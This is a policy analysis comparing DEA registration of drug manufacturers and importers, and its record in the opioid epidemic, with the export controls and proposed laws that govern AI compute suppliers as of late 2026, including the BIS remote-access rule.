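Importers kept the right to force a hearing, so their cases show what it does in practice. The three that reached the appeals court all concerned narcotic raw materials, such as opium and concentrated poppy straw, from which manufacturers extract morphine, codeine and thebaine.

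At the end of the 1990s, only Noramco and Mallinckrodt could import these materials. Johnson Matthey, which made oxycodone and hydrocodone in bulk, had to rely on them for its supplies. It applied to import its own in December 1998, and both suppliers objected and demanded a hearing. Penick applied in April 2000 to import raw materials and make drugs from them, and the same two companies objected. Chattem Chemicals applied in February 2001, and the objectors included Penick, whose own application was still undecided.

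The dates come from two opinions by Judge Henderson, *Noramco of Delaware, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2004) and *Penick Corporation, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2007).

| Applicant | Registration sought | Filed | Hearing | DEA approval | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson Matthey | Importer | December 1998 | January 2000 | May 2002 | 41 months |
| Penick | Importer | April 2000 | July and August 2001 | February 2003 | 34 months |
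| Chattem | Importer | February 2001 | September and October 2002 | February 2006 | 60 months |
| Chattem | Bulk manufacturer | February 2001 | None | December 2001 | 10 months |

Chattem provides the most useful comparison because it applied to manufacture and to import on the same day. Competitors could not force a hearing on the application to manufacture, and the DEA approved it in ten months. The application to import went to a hearing and took five years. The comparison is imperfect because the DEA must also find that imports are necessary before it registers an importer, and because the government itself argued at the hearing that another importer might increase diversion from pharmacies and patients. Even so, the DEA had already inspected and approved Chattem's factory, and nobody disputed that its security was adequate.

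Competitors caused only part of this delay. A right to force hearings is much more damaging when the agency that holds them is slow, and in each of the three cases, more than half of the time passed after the hearing ended, while the administrative law judge and then the DEA's Deputy Administrator reached their decisions. The judge in Johnson Matthey's case recommended approval in September 2000, and the Deputy Administrator took another 20 months to adopt the judge's findings in full.

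Lawsuits could add to the wait. The DEA approved Penick in February 2003, but according to Henderson it did not register the company until 2004, after the court rejected Noramco's challenge.

The objectors lost all three cases. Noramco's main legal argument was that because the Act told the DEA to limit the number of importers, the agency had to ask whether the market needed another one. The DEA answered that limiting numbers is only a means of preventing diversion, so it did not have to consider whether competition was already adequate if a newcomer would not make diversion harder to control. Henderson accepted this as a reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Established companies could therefore no longer object simply that there were already enough of them.

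The objectors' factual arguments also failed. Noramco claimed that Penick's process was less efficient than its own, so Penick would need more opium, farmers in India would grow more, and more of the crop would be diverted there. The administrative law judge called the claim "speculative at best", and Penick's research director testified that Penick could also use the more efficient type of poppy. Penick later objected to Chattem's registration, complaining that the DEA had considered only the security of Chattem's factory and had ignored the effect on diversion further down the chain. The court found that the agency had considered that effect and had seen little evidence that another importer would increase diversion.

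Before its first shipment, Johnson Matthey did have to show the DEA how it would import, move and process the material, and it needed approval for any later changes. These conditions were sensible, and the hearing may have helped to produce them. But the DEA had imposed similar conditions on another company, McNeilab, in 1981, so it might have imposed these without the hearing.

These cases are a skewed sample. They involve companies with the money and patience to pursue a case for years, and all of them got their registrations. There are no judgments about companies that gave up, or that never applied because they expected a fight. The cases also don't show whether the risk of an objection made applicants improve their security before they filed.

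### Delay without objectors

An application to the DEA can move slowly even when no competitor has acted. Five notices from 2019 to 2021 give both the filing date and the last day for comments. The two dates were 110 days apart for Novitium Pharma, 123 for AMRI Rensselaer, 150 for Cedarburg Pharmaceuticals, 151 for Chattem and 312 for Patheon.

Competitors had about 60 of those days to comment in each case. The DEA took the rest to publish the notice, roughly 50 days for Novitium and 250 for Patheon, although the regulation requires it to publish "upon the filing" of an application. Five notices are too few to establish a typical delay, and they are not a random sample. They also cover only the time up to the end of the comment period, not the time the agency then takes to decide. Still, shortening the comment period by a month would have made little difference to Patheon's wait.

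The DEA itself can also oppose a registration. Lyle Craker, a scientist in Amherst, Massachusetts, applied to grow marijuana for research, which required registration as a bulk manufacturer. In December 2004 the agency issued an order to show cause, which proposed to deny his application partly on the ground that registering him would be inconsistent with the public interest. It published its final refusal, *Lyle E. Craker; Denial of Application* (2009), in January 2009, more than four years after the order and even longer after he applied.

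The 1995 reform removed only the hearings that competitors forced, so it could not help an applicant in Craker's position. In 2026, however, the DEA set itself a processing target for firms using the lighter registration for state-licensed medical marijuana. Under the eCFR, it must "make every effort" to process the earliest applications within six months.

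## Did registration stop drugs from being diverted?

American pharmacies and practitioners received 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills from 2006 through 2012, about 35 a year for every person in the country. CNN (2019) reported the total from a Washington Post analysis of ARCOS, the DEA's transaction database. Prescription opioids are the hardest case for the drug model because every firm that made, distributed or dispensed those pills needed a DEA registration.

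The total counts shipments, and much of what the firms shipped was lawful medicine. The Washington Post (2019) analysed sales to pharmacies and practitioners, so its figures don't show how many pills went to people recovering from surgery and how many went to dealers.

Shipments grew by about half in six years, from 8.4 billion pills in 2006 to 12.6 billion in 2012, according to Conduit Street's *DEA Data* (2019), an article from a Maryland county government blog. Three manufacturers made 88 percent of the pills and six companies distributed 75 percent. Purdue Pharma, which many plaintiffs accuse of starting the epidemic with OxyContin, made only about 3 percent. Shipments rose even though the DEA had few large firms to watch at the top of the chain, much as Congress had intended.

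### How the shipment figures became public

The DEA had these figures for years before the public saw them. The first large release covered only West Virginia, where the reporter Eric Eyre found that companies had shipped 780 million pills in six years, or 433 for each resident, about twice the national rate. Drug companies had called the data proprietary, and Eyre got them only when a county judge unsealed documents that the DEA had sent to the state's attorney general, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2019).

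The national figures came out through a lawsuit that about 1,300 cities, counties and Native American tribes had brought against opioid companies. The plaintiffs subpoenaed the DEA for its data. The trial judge ordered the agency to hand over the data but barred the plaintiffs from publishing them. The Washington Post and HD Media, a West Virginia newspaper publisher, then asked three of the counties for their copies under state public-records laws. The companies objected that the data were confidential business information, and the DEA objected that the data were crucial to law enforcement.

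The judge had rejected much the same arguments when the DEA used them against the plaintiffs, partly because market data more than three years old posed no competitive risk, but this time he accepted them. In June 2019, the Sixth Circuit ruled in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2019) that he had abused his discretion. He then lifted the secrecy for data up to the end of 2012, according to a later Sixth Circuit order in the same litigation, *In re Nat'l Prescription Opiate Litig* (2019). Data for two more years brought the total to over 100 billion pills, according to The Press Democrat's *More than 100 billion pain pills saturated US over nine years*.

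Outsiders used the data as soon as they had them. The Sixth Circuit noted that the plaintiffs had used the data to identify manufacturers and distributors they had not known about, and to drop companies they had sued by mistake.

### The DEA raised the limit

The most thorough account of the DEA's role is the *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019), by the Office of the Inspector General, the Justice Department's internal watchdog. After conducting 252 interviews, the office concluded that the DEA was slow to respond to the epidemic and did not effectively use its data or its strongest powers.

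The production quota is the clearest example. The DEA let manufacturers make 34,482 kilograms of oxycodone in 2002 and 153,750 kilograms in 2013, an increase of 346 percent. The starting year may make the growth look steeper than it was, because the DEA had set lower quotas in 2002 in response to the abuse of OxyContin. But it then more than quadrupled the limit while the rate of opioid overdose deaths was rising by about 8 percent a year. (The Inspector General also gives a rise of 71 percent a year from 2013 to 2017, which cannot be right. It would put the death rate in 2013 below the review's own figure for 2000.)

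The agency cut the quota slightly from 2014 and by about a quarter for 2017. It needed no new law to do so because its regulations already allowed the Administrator to consider "any relevant factor", and the acting Administrator, Chuck Rosenberg, relied on that wording. The DEA did not amend the regulations to mention diversion and the opioid epidemic explicitly until 2018. The 2026 quota is a third of the 2013 peak but still well above the 2002 level.

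The generous quotas also gave companies facing lawsuits a legal argument. Many answered that they had produced only what the DEA permitted, according to Axios' *DOJ watchdog slams DEA for approving large surge in opioid production* (2019). Quotas are meant to cap production, but the companies could present them as official approval of the amount they made.

### Why the DEA stopped using immediate suspensions

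The Inspector General counted the DEA's immediate suspensions, which stop a registrant's business at once, and its orders to show cause, which do not:

| Fiscal year | Immediate suspensions | Orders to show cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 24 | 50 |
| 2009 | 28 | 74 |
| 2010 | 38 | 65 |
| 2011 | 59 | 65 |
| 2012 | 45 | 55 |
| 2013 | 14 | 43 |
| 2014 | 8 | 32 |
| 2015 | 5 | 62 |
| 2016 | 10 | 56 |
| 2017 | 6 | 79 |

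A former DEA official attributed the fall to the end of two large operations in Florida against "pill mills", clinics that handed out opioids with no legitimate medical purpose. Florida accounted for 65 of the 142 suspensions in 2010–2012 and only one in the next five years. But without Florida, suspensions still fell from an average of about 26 a year to about eight, so the DEA had also become much less willing to suspend registrants elsewhere.

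Part of the reason was a court case. In February 2012 a federal judge temporarily blocked the DEA's suspension of Cardinal Health, one of the largest wholesalers, because the agency had not shown him how the company posed an imminent threat. He ruled for the DEA later that month, after it produced evidence it had left out. According to the head of the DEA's litigation section, the judge complained that the agency was "cutting corners" in its evidence. A manager who had worked on the case said that suspensions slowed afterwards.

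The DEA's investigators and lawyers also worked badly together. In March 2015 investigators asked for the immediate suspension of a California doctor. They had text messages and pictures showing that he traded opioids for sex with three young patients who were addicts. The lawyers replied that the file contained none of the prescriptions or patient records they needed to prove improper prescribing. The investigators took the case to federal prosecutors instead, and the doctor eventually went to prison. He did not surrender his DEA registration until November 2016, 20 months after the investigators' request.

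Some observers blamed Congress, which passed the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act in 2016. The act defined the "imminent danger" that justifies an immediate suspension. The DEA now has to show a substantial likelihood that death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse will follow unless it suspends the registrant at once. Robert Patterson, a former acting head of the agency, told the Inspector General that harm from a year earlier would no longer justify an immediate suspension. He thought the main effect was that investigators had to send evidence to the lawyers as soon as they got it.

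The Act cannot explain the fall in the table, because three years before it passed, the number of suspensions had already dropped by more than two thirds. The Act may have made it harder for the number to recover, but the figures for 2016 and 2017 are too small and too early to show whether it did.

The ordinary procedure was slow. From 2010 to 2017, the Administrator took an average of ten months to decide a case after the administrative law judge made a recommendation. Even after a revocation, a doctor or company could apply for a new registration the next day. One of the agency's lawyers described a doctor who lost his registration for serious misconduct, moved to another state and got a new one there, despite concerns from the office that had revoked the first.

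### Suspicious orders and the Masters case

In 2008 the DEA built a central database for suppliers' reports of suspicious orders. The Inspector General found that it held reports from eight of the roughly 1,400 companies required to file them. All eight had signed agreements with the DEA, after earlier violations, that required them to report to headquarters. The other companies followed the regulation, which required them to notify their local DEA office. The Inspector General's staff asked several local offices for those reports, but none could find them.

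The DEA's transaction database, ARCOS, was more complete but out of date. Some companies reported quarterly, so analysts could not prepare their list of suspect buyers for 2017 until some time in 2018. ARCOS could show where oxycodone had gone the previous year, but was little help against a pharmacy that had started selling to dealers the month before. It also omitted nine opioid compounds, including tramadol, which medical examiners detected in 949 people who died of overdoses in Florida.

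Some suppliers ignored their own warnings. The DEA first tried to revoke the registration of Masters Pharmaceutical, a wholesaler, in October 2008. In April 2009, the company signed an agreement with the agency to maintain a programme for detecting and preventing diversion. Its computer program held unusual orders for review, but employees rarely did the investigation needed to clear them, according to the summary in Justia's *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. DEA* (2017). The DEA revoked the company's registration. Masters challenged the decision and lost in the federal appeals court in Washington, almost nine years after the DEA's first attempt.

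According to the D.C. Circuit (2017), a wholesaler that receives a suspicious order must first report it to the DEA, which the court called a "relatively modest" requirement. The wholesaler must then either refuse to ship the order or investigate it, and can ship only if it determines that diversion is unlikely. For example, a small-town pharmacy that suddenly orders eight times its usual amount of oxycodone might explain that its only competitor has closed. The wholesaler could fill the order after checking this explanation, but it could not ship the pills unchecked and leave the investigation to the DEA.

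The court also agreed with the DEA that any order held by Masters' program was presumptively suspicious. This is fair to a company that chose its own settings, but a wholesaler with a sensitive program must report or investigate more orders than one with a crude program, and every order it neglects is evidence against it. Hull (2018), in *DEA Administrative Decisions*, reported that companies still found the rules on suspicious orders unclear after the ruling. Hull had worked on Masters' side of the case, but the Inspector General also thought the DEA should define a suspicious order more precisely.

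Congress addressed several of these problems in October 2018 in the SUPPORT Act, a broad law on the opioid crisis. The act defined "suspicious order" in statute and required the DEA to set up a central database for reports from all registrants. It also requires the DEA to give manufacturers and distributors anonymised ARCOS data every quarter, and these companies face civil or criminal penalties if they fail to review the data.

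The shared data are meant to catch buyers who split their orders among wholesalers. If a pharmacy buys 10,000 oxycodone tablets a month from each of four wholesalers, each wholesaler sees a customer of ordinary size. Before 2018, only the DEA could add up the orders. With the shared data, a wholesaler can also learn that the pharmacy is buying elsewhere. The Inspector General thought it too early to judge whether the Act would work. The Act did not end the delay in reporting, because companies can still report quarterly.

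### Where the drugs left the chain

Very little of the known diversion happened at the bulk manufacturers. The DEA told the Inspector General that OxyContin reached illegal users through fraudulent prescriptions, over-prescribing, theft, illegal sales, and patients who got prescriptions from several doctors. In 1996, the agency had also found little evidence that methylphenidate was being diverted from factories. Both accounts come from the DEA itself, and the Inspector General doesn't break down diversion by stage, so the share lost at each stage is unknown.

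The DEA checked manufacturers and distributors much more closely than pharmacies and doctors. It inspected manufacturers and distributors before registering them and at least once every three years afterwards. It rarely investigated doctors or pharmacists before registering them, and if an applicant with a valid state licence did not mention past misconduct, the agency did not look for any. By 2017 the DEA had 1.7 million registrants, about 3,300 for each investigator. One investigator complained of having to inspect the same registrants repeatedly to complete the annual work plan.

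One field office took a different approach and, from 2013 to 2016, targeted pharmacies in its area that dispensed unusually large amounts of pills. In that operation, 134 registrants surrendered their registrations. The operation was not in the office's work plan, and the manager in charge felt that her superiors just wanted the plan completed.

The strict registration of bulk manufacturers may have worked well against theft from factories but had little effect on the opioid epidemic. A factory with a secure vault and accurate records can still supply a pill mill through a series of lawful sales. For the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, a 1987 law also requires the buyer to identify itself and certify that its purpose is lawful. The same requirement would have done little about opioids, since a pharmacy serving a pill mill could have certified that it was buying medicine to fill prescriptions.

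Manufacturers still mattered because the DEA controlled how much they could produce in total. The DEA could not tell from national figures which patients were in pain, but it could see that production had more than quadrupled in 11 years and ask why. It also had the legal power to refuse the increases. Weak enforcement therefore explains more of the failure than weak law, although vague rules on suspicious orders and the right to reapply immediately made enforcement harder. Better enforcement at the factories alone would not have been enough, because doctors, pharmacies and the wholesalers that supplied them committed most of the misconduct.

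### What happened when the supply fell

Shipments of oxycodone and hydrocodone peaked in 2011 and were 45 percent lower by 2019, according to The Washington Post's *The opioid crisis is still very real despite fewer pain pills*. The quota cannot have started the decline, because the DEA's limit for oxycodone was still higher in 2013 than in any earlier year. The peak coincided with the Florida operations, which led to 118 arrests and closed at least 40 clinics. This fits the view that enforcement near the patient was more effective, but Purdue had also changed OxyContin's formula, so the timing alone does not prove that view.

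Quotas may have contributed later on. Opioid prescriptions fell by more than 36 percent between January 2017 and August 2019, while the DEA was sharply cutting production quotas (*Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply*, Anchorage Daily News, 2019). But prescribing was already falling before the first large cut. Lower quotas might have forced doctors to prescribe less, or the DEA might have been responding to falling demand.

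The smaller supply of pills did not reduce total opioid deaths. Deaths from heroin had risen sharply since about 2010, and by 2017 the death rate from all opioids was 15 per 100,000 people, five times the rate in 2000. The 300 counties that had received the most pills per person later had the highest death rates from heroin and illegal fentanyl, according to The Washington Post.

This pattern has two possible explanations, and both may be true. Years of plentiful pills may have left more people addicted in those counties, and the later restrictions may have pushed some of them towards more dangerous drugs. The Inspector General cites a presidential commission that considered the second explanation plausible. In either case, DEA registration could do nothing about drugs that traffickers made and sold outside the registered chain.

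Quotas can also be too low for patients' needs. The evidence for this is stronger in the 2026 hydromorphone shortage than in the case of oxycodone, where wholesalers' own limits may explain why patients had difficulty getting the drug. A national quota is too crude to reliably prevent either diversion or shortages, because it can be high enough to supply a pill mill in Florida while a hospital elsewhere is short of a drug it needs for surgery.

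## What does the law already require of compute suppliers?

As of December 2026, a cloud company can rent 100,000 AI chips to a customer in Ohio without any permission comparable to what a wholesaler needs from the DEA before selling any oxycodone there. Nearly all the duties that American law puts on compute suppliers are export controls, and the most important took effect only in November 2026.

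### The remote-access rule

For several years, companies headquartered in China have been unable to lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they appeared able to rent them abroad. As demand in China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, and data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

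The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this trade. It is an interim final rule, which means that it took effect, on 19 November, before BIS had considered any public comments. (The text refers to "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, because an executive order changed the government's vocabulary.)

Under the rule, a company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to restricted customers. A company is a restricted customer if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. The German subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts. The data centre can be in any foreign country, including a close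 ally. BIS reviews applications case by case, and none of its usual licence exceptions applies.

National Law Review converted the threshold into hardware:

| Chip or system | Approximate TPP of one unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

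This is a low threshold. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the rule covers customers who rent far too few chips to train a frontier model. BIS says it also wants to prevent restricted companies from running advanced models, which takes far fewer chips than training them.

The threshold measures how much computing power a customer can use at once and, on its face, ignores how long the customer uses it. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for one day exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though it gets about 255 times as much computation.

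A cloud company cannot avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work among its buildings, because the threshold also applies across "linked data centers". These are sites connected by physical or digital networks to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. It is unclear whether an operator must add up the compute it provides to separate restricted customers, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out. A cloud company with 100 small Chinese customers using ten H100s each would need a licence if their use is added together, but not if each customer is counted separately.

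Customers can also split their orders among suppliers. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies, none of which would cross the threshold alone. The developer would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training. Running ten copies of a finished model would be much easier.

### Chips already in place

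The rule continues to apply after the chips arrive. If a data centre in Johor installs 5,000 H100s for Malaysian customers and later gives a Chinese company remote access to 1,000 of them, the operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

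Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that an operator must have the licence by then, so a pending application is not enough. By contrast, the DEA lets a registered drug manufacturer that applied for renewal in time keep operating until the agency decides.

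The rule does not define "significant", though BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. Operators that miss the deadline may "face future export restrictions". BIS could stop them from getting more American chips. That would be a serious threat to a growing cloud company, but a much weaker one to a company that already has all the chips it needs.

### What a seller must find out

Under the rule, BIS expects a chip seller that supplies servers to a foreign data centre to find out how the data centre checks who its users are, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The seller must keep records of this. If it ships without a licence, it must also tell the buyer that a later change to a restricted use would need BIS's permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

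Suppose an operator in Thailand orders 2,000 H100s from a Taiwanese server maker but refuses to discuss its customers because its contracts are confidential. BIS will presume that the server maker knows the chips are for a restricted use, and the server maker will need a licence to ship them unless it can resolve the doubt. In export law, "knowledge" already includes awareness of a high probability, so sellers could never rely on wilful ignorance. Now a seller that honestly doesn't know how the chips will be used may also need a licence if the buyer won't answer.

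This gives operators a strong reason to check their customers, because operators that don't may be unable to buy chips. But it also makes every seller repeat the same investigation of an operator. A drug wholesaler can look up whether a pharmacy is registered. No equivalent list of approved data centres exists, so two server makers could examine the same operator and reach different conclusions.

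Operators may also have to check their customers' clients. In the preamble, BIS explains that the rule covers unrestricted customers that use a data centre to train or help train a model for a restricted company, or that provide models to one. If a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to build a model for a Chinese bank, the operator may need a licence because of the bank, which it may not know about. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators will have to renegotiate contracts to get information about these clients.

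Under one exception, restricted companies can rent unlimited compute for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose. A Chinese online shop could rent 5,000 H100s in Thailand to choose which shoes to show its customers, but it could not also use them to write product descriptions.

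Most of the rule is diversion control, because it governs who gets the compute. The exception for recommender systems is a small part that governs how the compute is used, and it is only as reliable as someone's ability to tell what the chips are doing. Knowing who the customer is isn't enough, since the same customer might run both recommenders and other AI systems on the same hardware.

### Shipments to five more countries

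The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal and can add other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exemption for transactions among preapproved companies, but BIS's summary names only the first five countries.

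Recipients with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report of the products shipped, their TPP, the parties and the destination. These reports resemble the ones drug manufacturers file with ARCOS, but they will show only what suppliers shipped to exempt companies in five countries. A report of 10,000 chips delivered to an American company's data centre in Singapore would not include the names of the customers who rented them.

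BIS also warns that it may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries whose governments tolerate evasion, or lower their status in the export-control system. A supplier in such a country could lose access to chips because of what its competitors did.

### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS used to advise that providing computational capacity through a cloud was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations. It reached this conclusion in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The agency's reason, quoted by WilmerHale, was that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

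The new rule regulates the chips, which avoids a direct contradiction. The regulations cover transfers within a foreign country, and BIS now treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer. On this view, the 1,000 H100s in Johor are transferred when the Chinese customer logs in, even though they stay in the same racks.

BIS has a fairly strong legal case when a company ships new chips to a data centre that it knows will serve restricted customers, since export controls have long depended on how a buyer will use an item. The case is weaker for chips already abroad, because the only change may be a new rental contract. It is weakest for services that began before the rule, because nobody exports anything and the use does not change. WilmerHale observes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

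BIS's past support for the Remote Access Security Act adds to the doubt about whether it already has power over remote access. The bill, which has not become law, would extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to cover such access. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the new power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because agencies also support bills to confirm powers they already have.

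Since October 2023, BIS has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or another restricted country. BIS now maintains that the requirement always covered chips for data centres where such a company was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the total compute. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

The old and new controls can each apply where the other does not. If a data centre with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to a Chinese company, the company gets about 9.5 million TPP, which is under the new threshold, but it uses 60 percent of the data centre. On BIS's reading, an exporter that knew of this plan in 2024 needed a licence. If the data centre instead had 10,000 H100s and rented 1,000 to the company, the new control would apply and the old one would not, because the company would have access to 15.8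 million TPP but use only 10 percent of the data centre.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims about past deployments "contestable". The 2023 rule didn't expressly mention computing services, and companies had two published opinions that such services fell outside the regulations. Law firms that advise chip sellers and data centres have an interest in this view, but the opinions support it.

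A court may never settle the matter. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the usual grounds for challenging a federal agency, so a challenger would probably have to show that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers. Many suppliers may also be reluctant to sue because they need the agency's goodwill for their next licence.

The agency's position could also change for political reasons. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this unusual wording as evidence that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

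### The list of approved chip designers

The closest thing to a register of compute suppliers is a list of chip designers. BIS created the list in its January 2025 rule on due diligence by foundries and packaging firms.

A foundry may be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar customer's chip is meant for a phone or for an AI data centre, and the customer may lie. The foundry rule therefore contains a presumption that any advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. A foundry could originally overcome the presumption in three ways:

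- The chip came from an "approved" or "authorized" designer.
- The foundry packaged the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and verified that it had few enough transistors.
- An approved packaging firm did the packaging and verified the number of transistors.

The transistor count works as a test because AI chips are so large. The original rule generally set the limit at 30 billion transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion. A customer cannot easily hide an excess that large from the manufacturer, even if it lies about what the chip is for.

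Approved designers are companies that BIS has reviewed and placed on a published list. Authorised designers qualify largely by location, since they must be headquartered in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States. Israel is not one of those countries, and Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers without approved status will face immediate disruption.

The November 2026 rule made the list more important. Designers that are neither approved nor authorised can no longer rely on a transistor count if they are located in certain countries of concern or have a parent company there. According to Holland & Knight, foundries and packaging firms also need a licence to transfer certain AI chips to any destination for a designer without either status.

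BIS approval is close to a licence for the chip designer. BIS assesses the company rather than individual shipments, and a designer without approved or authorised status may be unable to get its chips from TSMC.

BIS approves chip designers to prevent a restricted company from having its own AI chips made through a front company, so it examines who the designer is. Approval does not require the designer to supervise what buyers do with the finished chips. Cloud companies that only buy chips and rent them out do not need approval.

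### Schemes that did not last

BIS has also tried to approve data centres. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened an existing programme for trusted foreign buyers to data centres in specified countries. BIS would vet an operator once, and suppliers could then ship chips to it without a licence for each shipment.

In January 2025, the Biden administration made such approvals part of a system set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. The small-order exception let each customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of certain advanced models.

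Operators with the highest level of approval could have built data centres in many countries without seeking permission each time, but they would have had to give the Bureau of Industry and Security 60 days' notice before moving chips from one country to another. An operator based in a closely allied country could have placed no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside that group of allies.

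These conditions were closer to a supplier's licence than any rule now in force. They applied to a company's ongoing business, and the company could lose its approval if it broke them. But they concerned the location and security of the chips, and an approved operator did not need BIS's consent to let a lawful customer train a dangerous model.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded both the Diffusion Rule and the system for approving data centres. The government never enforced the system, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. The rescission also removed the most obvious way for a chip seller to meet its new duties, which was to check whether BIS had already vetted the buyer.

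Two proposals from 2024 would have regulated cloud companies more directly. In January, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) programmes. Providers would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and their owners, make their foreign resellers do the same, and certify their programmes to the department every year. They would also have had to report when a foreign customer paid to train a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks.

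The reporting duty would have required the cloud company to tell the government about some of its customer's activities, but an American customer training an identical model would not have triggered a report. The proposal relied on emergency powers against foreign cyber threats. The government had not finalized it by January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, on which the AI provisions depended.

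The same order had required companies to report the location and power of any very large computing cluster they owned, including clusters inside the United States. The provisional threshold was 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. This duty applied to companies that supplied their own compute as well as to cloud companies, but it ended with the order.

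In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that included a stronger domestic duty. The bill is best known for its safety requirements for developers, but one section covered operators of computing clusters. That section used the same threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second and applied whenever a customer used enough compute to train a covered model. A model was covered if training it took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million.

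The operator would have had to:

- record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat the check each time the customer came back for that much compute;
- keep records of access and make the records of its checks available to the state's attorney general for seven years;
- be able to shut down promptly all the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

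SB 1047 would have applied regardless of the customer's nationality, so it would have covered the American company in Virginia whose model can break into hospital networks, at least if the company had used a Californian cluster. The cluster's operator would have had to ask what the customer was training and be able to stop the training. The operator would not have needed a licence or had to judge whether the model was safe.

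Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but places no duties on cluster operators.

### Bills before Congress

Congress may soon strengthen the controls on chips sent abroad. In early December 2026, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to include three bills in the annual defence act, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The bills were not yet law then, but they have a good chance because Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

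The proposed Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location of advanced chips sent abroad or monitoring inventories of them. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might be infeasible. Eastland reports that Nvidia has since announced it will require smaller specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software.

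The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also contains provisions against Chinese AI companies remotely accessing chips in foreign data centres. If Congress passes these provisions, they could settle some of the doubt about BIS's authority, depending on the final wording. The separate Remote Access Security Act would then matter much less.

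In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a less strict bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Drug wholesalers are legally required to report suspicious orders, yet the DEA received very few usable reports before 2018. A voluntary scheme would probably draw reports from companies that already take misuse seriously, but not from those that don't want to lose a customer.

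### Supply within a country

The November rule does not reach data centres in the United States. Chips installed in Virginia have not left the country, so renting them out is neither an export nor a transfer within a foreign country, even if the customer is Chinese, according to National Law Review. A German data centre therefore needs an American licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a company in Shanghai, but an American data centre does not need one under this rule. Other laws, such as sanctions against named companies, may still forbid the deal.

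Suppliers need no federal licence to serve American customers. There is no register of suppliers, and they have no general duty to ask what a large customer is training. They have the same legal obligations as any other business, plus any in their contracts. Google, Microsoft and Amazon can also use their own chips in the United States without telling a regulator how many they have.

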